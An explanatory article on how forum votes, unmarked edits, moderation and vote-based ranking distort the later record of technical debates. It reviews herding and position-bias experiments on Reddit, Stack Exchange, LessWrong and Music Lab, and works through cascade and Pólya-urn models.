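# How votes, edits and moderation distort the record of technical debates online

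## What a forum thread preserves and what it loses

Programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers argue about technical questions on internet forums and question-and-answer sites, where people reply to one another in public and vote on what others have written. The arguments stay online, and someone who looks up the same question years later may find them. Posts and comments are shown with a score, usually upvotes minus downvotes, which also helps decide their order on the page. A reader short of time will tend to take a high score and a high place on the page as signs that an argument held up.

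### One claim, from posting to a reader two years later

Suppose a researcher posts that her probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, detects the model's false statements 95% of the time. Three friends upvote the post within ten minutes, which keeps it on the front page through the afternoon, when most people look. The first comment, a compliment with a small question, gets 40 points. Two days later, a stranger points out in a longer comment that four fifths of the test sentences also appear in the training data, and that the probe gets only 75% right on the rest. Most readers have moved on by then, and the stranger's comment gets 4 points.

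The researcher checks, finds the stranger is right, and changes 95 to 75 without marking the edit. The post keeps the 120 points that people gave to the stronger claim. The stranger now seems to be objecting to something nobody wrote. Further down, two users quarrel about whether probes are any use, and a moderator deletes the whole exchange, including one reply with a good counterexample.

Two years later, a student follows a link to the thread and finds a correct figure, where the first readers found a wrong one. She also sees a friendly comment at the top and a puzzling objection near the bottom. Because the original wording and the counterexample are gone from the page, she cannot tell that the objection led to the correction. The vote total of 120 doesn't show the order in which the votes came, or how many people read the post, disagreed and left without voting.

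A milder case occurred on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where much of the debate on AI safety takes place. In the comments on LessWrong's guide for users, a commenter points out wrong syntax in the section on inserting images, and the person who edits the guide replies that it is fixed. Both comments are still there, but the section has been replaced by a short note that an overview of the new editor has yet to be written.

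How later readers reach a thread also matters, and it is changing. *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a significant fall in Reddit's traffic from search engines, while more users were signing in. Readers who come from a feed see threads its software picked, rather than ones they found by searching for an answer.

### Record and distortion

The record of a debate consists of the text, scores, page order and replies that a later reader can still see. The record is distorted when it gives that reader a different impression than they would get from all the arguments and the judgments of people who had not yet seen how others voted.

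Losing part of a thread is different from distorting it. A moderator who removes two hundred advertisements can delete most of a thread's text without distorting the debate. A thread can also mislead readers when every comment is preserved, if the decisive objection sits below sixty comments that few people scroll past.

Scores are still useful despite the distortion, because readers can't read everything and need some filter. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues followed Reddit's feed of trending posts for about eleven months and found that 134,661 different posts reached its top hundred places, or more than 400 a day. The alternatives, showing the newest posts first or favoring famous authors, have biases too.

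Scores can help readers a good deal in choosing which posts to open, even when they track quality only weakly. Suppose score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, a weak one chosen only for illustration. The top twentieth of posts by score are then, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations better than posts as a whole (0.3 times 2.06, the average position of the top twentieth on a bell curve). That is around the 73rd percentile, so reading only those posts saves real time. But of two posts chosen at random, the one with the higher score is better only about 60% of the time. The same scores can therefore be nearly worthless for deciding which side of a dispute was right, which is what the student comparing 120 points with 4 is using them for.

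### Measuring against a quality nobody can see

To measure distortion directly, a researcher would have to know what the scores should have been, but nobody observes the true quality of an argument. Quality looks easy to judge in the invented thread because anyone can check whether test sentences also appear in the training data. Many technical disputes are about things that are harder to check, such as how far a result will generalise or which of two assumptions is more natural, so researchers use substitutes for true quality.

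One method is to assign votes at random. An experimenter gives an upvote at the start to some randomly chosen comments, leaves the others alone, and compares the scores later. Because the groups are random, their quality should be the same on average, so a gap in scores larger than chance would produce must come from the added vote. Experiments on herding, the accumulation of votes in one direction because earlier votes went that way, use this method. It provides the best evidence available on cause and effect, and nobody has to judge which comments were good. But it measures only an average effect, so it can't show whether the compliment deserved its place above the objection in the student's thread. The untouched comments are also an imperfect baseline, since real early votes have influenced their scores too.

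Another substitute is to have people judge the same text again after the excitement has passed. LessWrong does this in its annual review, a vote on posts that are at least a year old. LessWrong's *Site Meta*, an index of posts about the site, lists December 2023 as the opening date for the review of 2022's posts. But the second judges have usually seen the first score, and a post that sank at once may never get a second look. A post can also fall in a review because of new evidence that its first voters could not have known about, in which case their votes were reasonable and the drop is not a sign of distortion.

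Researchers can also remove names and scores from the arguments, ask specialists to rate them, and compare the ratings with the votes. Where the specialists agree, this method comes closest to measuring how good the arguments are. In an unsettled field they disagree, so the result depends on whom the researchers asked. Specialists are expensive, so samples stay small. In a small field, they may also have read the thread when it was new, or voted in it.

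### How the main sites score, sort and display

The sites differ in what a vote can do and in how much of the result a reader sees.

Reddit is a collection of communities, or subreddits, which users set up and moderate. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the score appears beside each one unless a subreddit's moderators hide comment scores. Reddit says in its app description that "relevant, high-quality posts rise to the top while low-effort ones fade out". Karma is a running total tied to a user's posts and comments, and some subreddits require a little of it before a newcomer may post. Reddit wants to rely less on that requirement and more on its own anti-abuse software, according to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026). Reddit keeps its ranking method private, so Chan and colleagues inferred it from outside. They found that new comments helped a post climb the trending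 feed, r/popular, and that climbing brought it more comments. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has since announced that r/popular would stop being a default feed, and complained that it mainly showed what the most active users liked, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). In October 2026 Reddit began splitting the home feed into For You, which includes recommendations, and Following, which shows only communities the user has joined. Hawkins (2026), in *Reddit Is Adding A Popular TikTok Feature, But Users Aren't Happy*, noted that even Following is not chronological, and that some users could now sort it only by "Best" or "New".

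**Hacker News** is a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to its FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since it was submitted, and comments are ranked the same way. The site then adjusts the ranking for users' flags, overheated discussions, particular accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions, so nobody can work out the order from votes and time alone. Stories can only be upvoted. Users above a karma threshold can downvote comments, except direct replies to their own, and the text of a downvoted comment fades. Readers other than the comment's author can't see its score. Moderators also give some overlooked stories another chance. One moderator, who writes as dang, describes a "second-chance pool" of old submissions from which software picks at random and places its picks on the lower part of the front page. Threads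 close to new comments after two weeks. The stranger in the invented case would have been in time, but a reader who found a second error two years later could not add a correction to the thread.

**Stack Exchange** is the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the programming site. Each page shows a question followed by its answers, sorted by score by default. Readers can vote answers and questions up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Other users may edit an answer, but readers can see earlier versions in its revision history. Downvotes were a point of pride early on. Stack Overflow's *the value of downvoting or how hacker news gets it wrong* (2009) criticised Hacker News for having none, but a correction was later added because users there with at least 100 karma could downvote comments. The writer had never noticed a comment with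 a negative score. If someone writing for one voting site could misread another, a casual visitor has little chance of knowing which votes a score leaves out.

LessWrong uses "karma" for both the score of a single post or comment and a user's total over all contributions. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), runs on a version of the same software and uses the word in the same way. On both sites, votes from users with more karma count for more, and comments carry a separate agreement vote. LessWrong ranks its list of latest posts with the Hacker News formula, but in June 2024 its team made the "Enriched" front page the default for logged-in users. Moderators also choose about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had passed 30,000 subscribers by January 2025, so a curated post gets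 some of its readers because moderators chose it.

The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers in that field. Every post there automatically appears on LessWrong too, with two vote totals. Any LessWrong user can change the first, ordinary karma, but only people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can change the second.

| Site | Votes | Usual order | What a later reader sees |
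|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Up or down on posts and comments | Private ranking method; feeds differ between users | Scores, unless moderators hide those of comments |
| Hacker News | Up on stories; up or down on comments | Points against age, then adjustments | Points on stories; faded text on downvoted comments |
| Stack Exchange | Up or down on questions and answers | Answers by score | Scores, the accepted answer, revision history |
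| LessWrong and Alignment Forum | Up or down, with unequal weights; separate agreement vote on comments | Points against age; a different default for logged-in users | Karma, agreement totals, a second karma figure on Alignment Forum posts |
| EA Forum | As on LessWrong | Karma against age | Karma and agreement totals |

### Why AI alignment is a fitting case

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Much of its argument appeared on forums before it reached journals, and some was never published in one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationality forum LessWrong in 2009, had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, so the forum and the field were linked from the start, and his essays drew readers interested in both subjects. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used a 2019 forum post,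 "What failure looks like", to describe how people might gradually lose control of AI systems. The discussion was long enough that Ben Pace of the LessWrong team published a digest of it in July 2020, and a newcomer might well read the digest instead of the comments.

Journal referees give the author their objections in private before publication, and the text then stays fixed. Journals distort the record in their own ways, but they don't show readers a running vote total beside each argument. On a forum, commenters do the refereeing in public after publication, and how many people see an objection depends on votes and sorting. Alignment research is a small field, so the people who vote on a post are often the same specialists a researcher would want as independent judges of it. Alignment researchers now also publish many papers and company reports, so the forums no longer hold the whole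 debate, but they still hold many of the early arguments and the scores readers gave them at the time.

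## How early votes change later votes

Ten upvotes on an argument are quite informative if the voters judged it separately, but may be hardly more informative than two if each voter relied on the votes already there. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this can happen in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, people sensibly follow earlier choices and so stop revealing what they know themselves. A cascade can form even when nobody is lazy or eager to fit in.

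### How two votes can settle a score

Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and readers vote on it one at a time. Each reader forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. She also sees every earlier vote, in order, and votes for whichever verdict is more likely given those votes and her own impression. If both verdicts are equally likely, she goes with her own impression.

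The first reader has only her own impression, so she votes according to it. The second reader can tell from her vote what she thought. If he agrees, he votes the same way. If he disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he goes with his own impression. In both cases, others can tell from his vote what he thought.

If the first two readers both vote up, the third knows that both had favourable impressions. Even if her own is unfavourable, it cancels only one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance that the argument is sound, so she votes up. Because she would vote up whatever her own impression, the fourth reader learns nothing from her vote and faces the same choice. He votes up too, as does everyone after him. If the first two votes split, they cancel out, and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

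A cascade starts once one side leads by two votes. Two readers in a row are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the other 42% of cases they split and the process starts again. The cascade therefore goes the wrong way with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. It usually starts early, because the chance that six readers vote without starting one is about 7%.

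If 25 readers vote without seeing one another's votes, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. The readers in the cascade judge arguments just as well, but most of their judgments don't affect the score. Their verdict is about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent voters, and another thousand votes would not improve it. If ten independent voters upvote an argument, the odds that it is sound are nearly 4,800 to 1. If the first two of ten upvotes started a cascade, the odds are only a little over 5 to 1.

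Suppose the author's friend casts the first upvote without reading the argument, and everyone else takes it for an honest judgment. If the argument is unsound, the next reader still likes it 30% of the time, which starts a cascade in its favor. The other 70% of the time, the score is level again and the argument's chance of winning returns to the usual 15.5%. In total, the chance that an unsound argument wins rises from 15.5% to about 41%. The researcher in the invented thread had three friends upvote her post, which in this model decides the outcome before any stranger votes.

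### Where forums depart from the model

Most forum readers don't vote. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) estimated that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though their data did not show this directly. At that rate, a comment that 2,000 people read gets five votes. An early upvote can then raise a score by prompting votes from people who would otherwise have read the comment and moved on. It could also discourage votes if readers think the comment already has the points it deserves.

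In the model, a reader who sees ten upvotes in a row knows that only the first two carried information. A forum reader who sees only a total of 10 can't tell whether it came from ten upvotes in a row or from fifteen upvotes and five downvotes. She may well treat it as ten separate opinions, which would make her more confident than she should be under the model.

Other differences make forums more reliable than the model. Readers can see the argument itself, so someone who checks the reasoning can have much better evidence than an impression that is right 70% of the time. In the model, anyone whose own evidence is right more than about 84.5% of the time should vote against a cascade that contradicts it, however long the cascade has run. The stranger who compared the test sentences with the training data has evidence this strong. But her downvote would take the post from 120 points to 119,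 and nobody who saw the new score could tell that someone had checked and found a mistake.

Some people also vote to move a score toward what they think it should be. They will upvote a decent comment at −1 but leave the same comment alone at 30. Their votes pull scores toward the middle, whereas a cascade makes scores more extreme.

### One random vote on a news site

Past voting data can't easily show how strongly early votes influence later ones. Comments with good early votes tend to get good later votes, but this would happen even if everyone voted independently, because good comments please early and late readers alike. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the effect of early votes from that of quality on three Stack Exchange sites, which cover English, mathematics and everyday computing and held about 1.9 million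 answers. They looked for variables that shift an answer's early votes but have no other link to its later ones, and used only the part of the early vote that those variables predict. Ordinary regression gave estimates of the first votes' effect that were 1.8 to 2.3 times as large as this method's. So roughly half of what looks like influence in such data may be something else, most plausibly quality. The method depends on the variables having no other link to later votes, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this with the data alone.

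Experiments that assign votes at random don't need that assumption. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran one for five months on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name for legal reasons. Out of 101,281 new comments, they randomly chose 4,049 to receive an upvote and another 1,942 to receive a downvote, and left the rest alone. (MIT News mistakenly reported that they had altered all 101,281.) The site did not sort comments by popularity, as a LessWrong post about the experiment, *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, points out. An added upvote therefore didn't move a comment up the page, and could affect readers only through the score they saw.

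The first person to view a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. This increase is relative, so if 5 viewers in 100 would have upvoted anyway, between 6 and 7 would do so after the added upvote. Viewers were not significantly more likely to downvote these comments, so extra downvotes did not offset the added upvotes. Comments with an added upvote finished with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

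The added downvotes had no such lasting effect. They made further downvotes more likely but also drew extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the final ratings.

A comment's score can rise because more people vote on it, even if nobody's opinion of it changes. Suppose people on a site cast four upvotes for every downvote. Ten more voters will then add about six points to a comment's score, even if a downvote drew their attention to it. Duncan Watts, who had done earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that a general habit of upvoting would make it easier to explain why upvotes and downvotes had such different effects. Muchnik and colleagues list a natural tendency to upvote among the causes of the herding.

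An early upvote might also draw votes from people who like most things, while harsher readers stay away. To separate this from a change of opinion, Muchnik and colleagues followed the same users across many comments and looked at whether they voted up, voted down or abstained. Attracting such people would change the mix of voters, whereas changing opinions would raise the share of upvotes among voters of the same kind. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short summary for general readers, Taylor reports little evidence that the mix changed and some evidence that the share of upvotes rose. More people voted on the altered comments, so turnout also contributed. Taylor claims only that changed opinion is "at least one significant component" of the effect.

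"Opinion" here means how someone votes. A reader may think a comment is weak but not bother to downvote it because she sees that others like it. The share of upvotes among people like her then rises, although her view of the comment hasn't changed.

Muchnik and colleagues detected herding in comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. IT is the nearest of these to a technical debate, but the result is only weak evidence that technical readers judge for themselves. Spread over seven topics, the 4,049 upvoted comments average fewer than 600 each, and a real effect is easier to miss in a smaller group. There is also no obvious reason why people would herd on business but not on economics. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, suggested that subjective or emotional topics might produce more herding, but the experiment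 was not designed to test this.

### The same test on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested the effects of random votes on Reddit, where votes influence how high posts and comments appear on the page. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program selected the newest post on the site every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and they subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment on the post at the top of Reddit's "rising" list.

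The post experiment covered 93,019 posts. The paper's introduction lists 128,316 comments for the comment experiment, but the three groups described under its methods add up to 96,486. The difference, 31,830, is exactly the size of the downvoted group, so the larger figure probably includes that group twice.

| | News site comments (Muchnik and colleagues) | Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) |
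|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Do votes affect page order? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average final score after an added upvote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No significant change |
| Average final score after an added downvote | No lasting change | 5% lower | 37% lower |
| Chance of a very high score after an added upvote | 30% higher | 25% higher | Little change |

The upvote effect also appeared in Reddit posts, at about half the size, but not in Reddit comments, even though the original experiment studied comments. Downvotes did lasting damage to both posts and comments on Reddit, whereas users of the news site had corrected the downvotes.

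Glenski and Weninger think Reddit's sorting accounts for most of the gain from an early upvote. An upvote lifts a new post to where more people see it, and because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, more viewers usually means more points. The comments they studied came from threads that were about to get crowded, and Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. In a large thread, one downvote could hide a comment from nearly everyone, including the people who might have corrected the score. They can't confirm this, because they didn't record where each comment stood on the page.

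The Reddit experiments don't isolate social influence bias, the change in a person's rating caused by seeing earlier ratings. If every Reddit user ignored scores and voted only on whatever appeared near the top, random early votes could still produce similar results.

The averages are also a poor guide to the typical post. Half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less. Glenski and colleagues found that an added upvote left this median unchanged, while an added downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. The upvote had its largest effect among the few posts that scored very high, and it made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A few very high scores can swing an average, and the difference in average post scores was clear only when the researchers excluded the top 1% of posts. Tests that compare ranks instead of averages did show a difference in the full data. For comments, these tests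 also showed a shift after an early upvote, but not after one delayed by an hour.

The comment results have another weakness, which is that the groups differ too much in size. Each comment had an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or neither, so each group should have held about 32,000 comments, give or take a few hundred. The actual sizes were 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952, and chance alone would practically never produce gaps that large. If comments dropped out of the sample for some reason, and more often from one group than from another, the groups may no longer have been equally good on average, and that difference could explain part of the 37% drop. The post experiment doesn't have this problem, since its three groups are about as even in size as they should be.

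An increase of 11% or 25% is large for a single vote, so a reader who sees one comment at 25 points and another at 20 should read very little into the difference. But the increase is far too small to explain why the compliment in the invented thread got 40 points and the stranger's objection got 4. Several early votes might have a larger effect. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote nudging", in which an author asks a few friends for upvotes just after posting, and call it the most common kind of vote manipulation. But they added only one vote to each item, so their results don't show the effect of several.

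### Whether technical readers follow the score

Most of the people in these experiments were reading general news, jokes and pictures. Programmers choosing between pieces of code have more reason to ignore a score, since they can read the code and run it.

In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025), Figl, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether seeing an answer's score affects how helpful people rate it. Their 91 participants, mostly students and professionals with programming experience, used an imitation of Stack Overflow with three questions about Python, such as how to write a guessing game. Each question had three answers, shown in random order, with code that did roughly the same job. One group saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the top, middle and bottom answers, while the other group saw no scores. Everyone rated each answer's helpfulness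 from 1 to 7.

Neither the scores nor the order of the answers had a detectable effect on participants' ratings. Showing the scores raised the top answer's rating relative to the bottom one's by about 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Explanatory notes at the top of a block of code raised ratings by 1.1 points among experienced programmers and 1.5 among novices, so the participants were evidently paying attention to the answers themselves.

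This is decent evidence that a score doesn't strongly sway programmers who have read the alternatives. But judging by the reported p-value, the study could have missed an effect of about half a point on the gap between the top and bottom answers. The instructions also told participants to read all three answers, and as Figl and colleagues point out, people who have time to read everything don't need shortcuts. Someone rushing to fix a bug who finds fifteen answers may use the scores to decide which ones to read. Rating helpfulness in private, as participants did, is also different from adding a vote to a public total.

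However, Van Der Linden and colleagues found in a 2020 experiment, cited by Figl and colleagues, that details such as an answer's score affected which code people chose, whether or not the code was secure. People may rely more on shortcuts when choosing code to use than when rating three answers one by one.

Readers' own reports don't settle whether scores sway them. When Figl and colleagues asked participants which features of an answer mattered to them, the score came fourth out of five, behind the written explanation and both kinds of notes in the code. That ranking fits the study's results, but Reddit users in an earlier survey, which Glenski and Weninger mention, also said that other people's votes had little effect on their own. People may not notice the influence, or may not like to admit it.

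A better test would add random votes on a real technical site and count the votes that followed. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) added random upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow, but it studied whether the people who asked them became more active, so its results don't show how later readers voted.

### A planted comment on LessWrong

In February 2012, the LessWrong user Grognor noticed that the site's highest-scoring articles often had a first comment beginning with "upvoted". He suspected that such comments led other readers to upvote too. Another user, Boxo, offered the simpler explanation that when many people want to upvote an article, some of them will also say so in the comments.

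*LW anchoring experiment* describes a test of whether an early comment praising or criticizing an article changes its later votes. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who posted on LessWrong, set up a second account there and flipped a coin after publishing each new article. On heads, the second account commented "Upvoted", and on tails, "Downvoted". Each comment gave a stock reason, such as "rigorous use of math" or "too heavy on math", so that the praise and the criticism would be equally thoughtless. A few other authors agreed to do the same with their own articles. After 30 days, Gwern recorded each article's karma.

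The second account never voted on the articles, so later reports of planted upvotes and downvotes are wrong. The experiment tested whether a sentence about voting affects readers, and a changed score might affect them differently.

The final sample was 17 articles. The eight that got the "Upvoted" comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine that got "Downvoted" averaged about 21. About half of that gap comes from one very popular article with 120 karma. Without it, the "Upvoted" average falls to 33. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.11 with that article and 0.20 without it. So if the comments had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in nine, or one in five without the article.

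The sample is also too small to show that the comments had no effect. If they caused a 25% difference, as the added upvotes did on the news site, that would be roughly 5 points for an article that would otherwise get about 21 karma. Even without the outlier, the articles' scores typically varied by about 16 points around their group's average. With eight articles in one group and nine in the other, an experiment would detect a 5-point difference only about one time in ten. When Gwern replaced the outlier with the average of the other articles in its group, the plausible effect of praise over criticism ranged from 7 points lower to 32 points higher, which includes no effect, a moderate effect and a very large one.

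Gwern also tried a Poisson model, a standard way of analysing counts, which gave a p-value of 0.000002 even without the popular article. That p-value is unreliable because the basic model assumes that votes arrive independently, in which case scores should vary by no more than about 4 or 5 points around an average of 21. Scores for the articles with the "Downvoted" comment varied by about 12. Articles differ in quality and audience, and herding would itself make scores vary more, so the model treats ordinary variation as an effect of the comments.

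Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Every article got either a thoughtless positive comment or a thoughtless negative one, so there was no control group to show whether praise had raised scores or criticism had lowered them. LessWrong's users also voted the criticism down to about −6 on average, while leaving the praise near zero. The site hid comments with low scores, so some readers may never have seen the criticism.

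An experimenter would need about 150 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference, and more if a few articles became very popular.

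## How ranking enlarges small differences in votes

Most forums use votes to order the page, so early votes might still decide which comment wins even if a forum hid every score. An upvote moves a comment up, where more people read it, because readers start at the top and many stop before the bottom. Some of the extra readers upvote it too, which keeps it high or moves it higher and brings it even more readers. Position bias is the extra attention and votes that an item gets because of its place on the page.

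Unlike an information cascade, in which readers follow earlier votes, this loop can occur even when each reader judges honestly and knows nothing about anyone else's vote. The scores are misleading because far more people had the chance to vote on the top comment than on the others. The loop did not occur on the news site Muchnik and colleagues studied, which did not sort comments by popularity, but it may have occurred on Reddit.

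Extra readers help a comment only if more of them upvote than downvote. A comment that most people dislike will lose points faster near the top than at the bottom.

A single vote matters most when an item has few votes. If Hacker News's ranking formula raises a story's age to the power of 1.8, a figure chosen for illustration, a story that goes from 1 point to 2 can be 47% older and keep the same rank, while one that goes from 100 points to 101 can be only about half a percent older.

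### Two equally good answers

The standard mathematical model of such a loop is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. On a forum, the balls represent votes on two equally good answers. Each answer starts with one vote, and its chance of getting the next vote equals its share of the votes so far.

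The first new vote is equally likely to go either way, making the score 2 to 1 or 1 to 2. The leader then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next vote. So after two new votes, the score is 3 to 1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It is 1 to 3 with the same probability, and 2 to 2 in the remaining third of cases.

All possible scores stay equally likely however long the voting goes on. Any particular order of the next n votes in which the first answer gets k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that the first answer gets k votes is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 98 new votes, the first answer is equally likely to have 1, 50 or 99 votes in total. In the long run, its share of the votes is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

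Half the time, then, one of two equally good answers ends up with at least three times as many votes as the other. If voters had tossed coins instead, a split of 75 to 25 or worse in 100 votes would happen less than once in a million tries. Each answer's share of the votes also stabilizes as votes accumulate, so a reader who arrives late sees a large, stable lead that looks like the result of careful judgment.

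Now suppose that one answer starts with 2 votes and the other with 1. With probability 2/3 the first answer gets the next vote and has 3/4 of the total, and otherwise it has 1/2. Its average share is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as at the start. The average stays at 2/3 after every later vote, so by the time there are 300 votes in total, the one-vote lead has grown to an average of 100. If coin tosses decided each new vote, the average lead would still be one vote.

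The early leader ends up behind a quarter of the time. An answer that leads by 20 to 10 has the same expected share but ends up behind only about 3% of the time.

### How much better an answer has to be

The urn model leaves out quality and makes attention depend on the number of votes. On a real page, attention depends on rank instead, so an answer that leads by one vote gets all the extra attention that comes with the top place.

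Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, studied how an answer's quality and position together affect whether people choose it. They gave about 1,800 paid participants ten questions with known answers, such as how many dots were in a picture. A third of the participants wrote down their own guesses. The rest chose the better of two suggested answers, shown one above the other in random order. Participants who were told nothing about the order chose the top answer 52% of the time. This rose to 59% when the page labelled the top answer the most popular, although the label was arbitrary.

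A tilt of that size is enough to protect a lead. If the higher-ranked of two equally good answers gets 59% of the votes, then once it is ten votes ahead, the other has less than a 3% chance of ever catching up.

Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model with two sources of error. A voter chooses at random with probability r. Otherwise, she picks the top answer regardless of quality with probability p, and if she does neither, she picks the one she thinks is better. Let s be the share of these judging voters who prefer the answer that really is better. When that answer is in the lower place, its chance of getting the next vote is

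r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s.

The better answer will reliably overtake only if this is more than one half, which means s > 1/(2(1 − p)). The random votes help both answers equally, so r drops out. The estimate of p was 0.05 without the popularity label and 0.21 with it. If p is 0.2, more than 62.5% of judging voters must prefer the better answer. If p is 0.5 or more, no difference in quality can guarantee that it wins.

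Burghardt and colleagues set p to 0.2 and r to 0.09 in their simulations. With those values, if 60% of judging voters prefer the better answer, it gets 66% of the votes when it is in the top place but only 48% when it is in the lower one, so whichever answer takes the lead tends to keep it. If 70% prefer the better answer, it gets 55% of the votes even from the lower place and will eventually catch up. But making up a deficit of 200 votes would take about 1,800 more votes, which very few technical threads attract.

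In Burghardt and colleagues' simulations, a slightly worse answer often ended up ranked first even without a head start, and it could still be first after 20,000 votes. But the simulations were based on a simple experiment in which participants had only two answers to compare and could see both. A forum reader who stops after the top comment never compares it with another, which would make position matter more. Forum readers can also upvote several comments, so voting for one doesn't necessarily mean withholding a vote from another.

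### The same songs in eight worlds

A real thread happens only once, so nobody can check whether the same comment would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several versions of the same market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs.

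Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In both, about 1,400 people chose songs without information about other visitors. The rest were split at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

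Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, so for comparison they repeatedly split the independent group into two random halves and measured the difference between the halves.

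In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where downloads also determined the order of the songs. Salganik and colleagues concluded that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible. This fits the later model, in which only a large difference in quality reliably overcomes a bad position.

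The evidence that ranking caused the increase is weaker than the evidence that download counts had an effect, because ranking was not the only thing that changed between the two experiments. The second also replaced the grid with a column, and 74% of its visitors were female, compared with 36% in the first. Comparisons within each experiment are sound because each had its own independent group.

"Quality" in Music Lab means popularity among people who chose independently. The independent group in the first experiment made 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, so chance affected this measure as well and must explain some of the mismatch between quality and success. An argument can also be correct without being popular, and songs have no clear equivalent of correctness.

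In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) later reversed the popularity figures shown to some of the 12,207 participants in a similar music market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Separating position from visible votes

Salganik and colleagues treated the ranked column as a stronger form of social influence, but it also changed which songs people were likely to notice. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) points out that ranking by downloads uses social influence twice, through the counts and through the order. To measure the effect of order alone, an experimenter has to sort by votes and hide the vote counts.

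Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, ran an experiment with 100 science stories. They paid people 12 cents to recommend the stories they thought covered important topics. Participants saw neither the vote counts nor an explanation of the order. One group saw the stories in random order, and the researchers measured each story's appeal by the share of that group who voted for it.

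A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower in the list, but the most appealing story was only about four times as appealing as the least appealing one. The most appealing story would therefore get slightly fewer votes in a low place than the least appealing story would get at the top.

Two other groups saw the stories sorted by votes, starting from the same initial order. In each group the order hardly changed after about the first 50 participants, but different stories ranked highest. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, the correlation between votes in the two groups was indistinguishable from zero. That quarter contained only about 25 stories, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the experiment shows that the loop can produce unequal and inconsistent results when nobody sees a score. *Taming the unpredictability of cultural markets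 with social influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) also reports randomized experiments on ordering science stories, and concludes that unpredictability is not an inherent property of social influence.

Sorting by votes did help participants find good stories. For most participants, stories from the most appealing fifth filled at least 40% of the first 20 places, compared with about 20% under random order. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* reports a similar result from a simulation. When looking through more items takes a little effort, some preference for popular items raises the average quality of what people choose, but too much lowers it.

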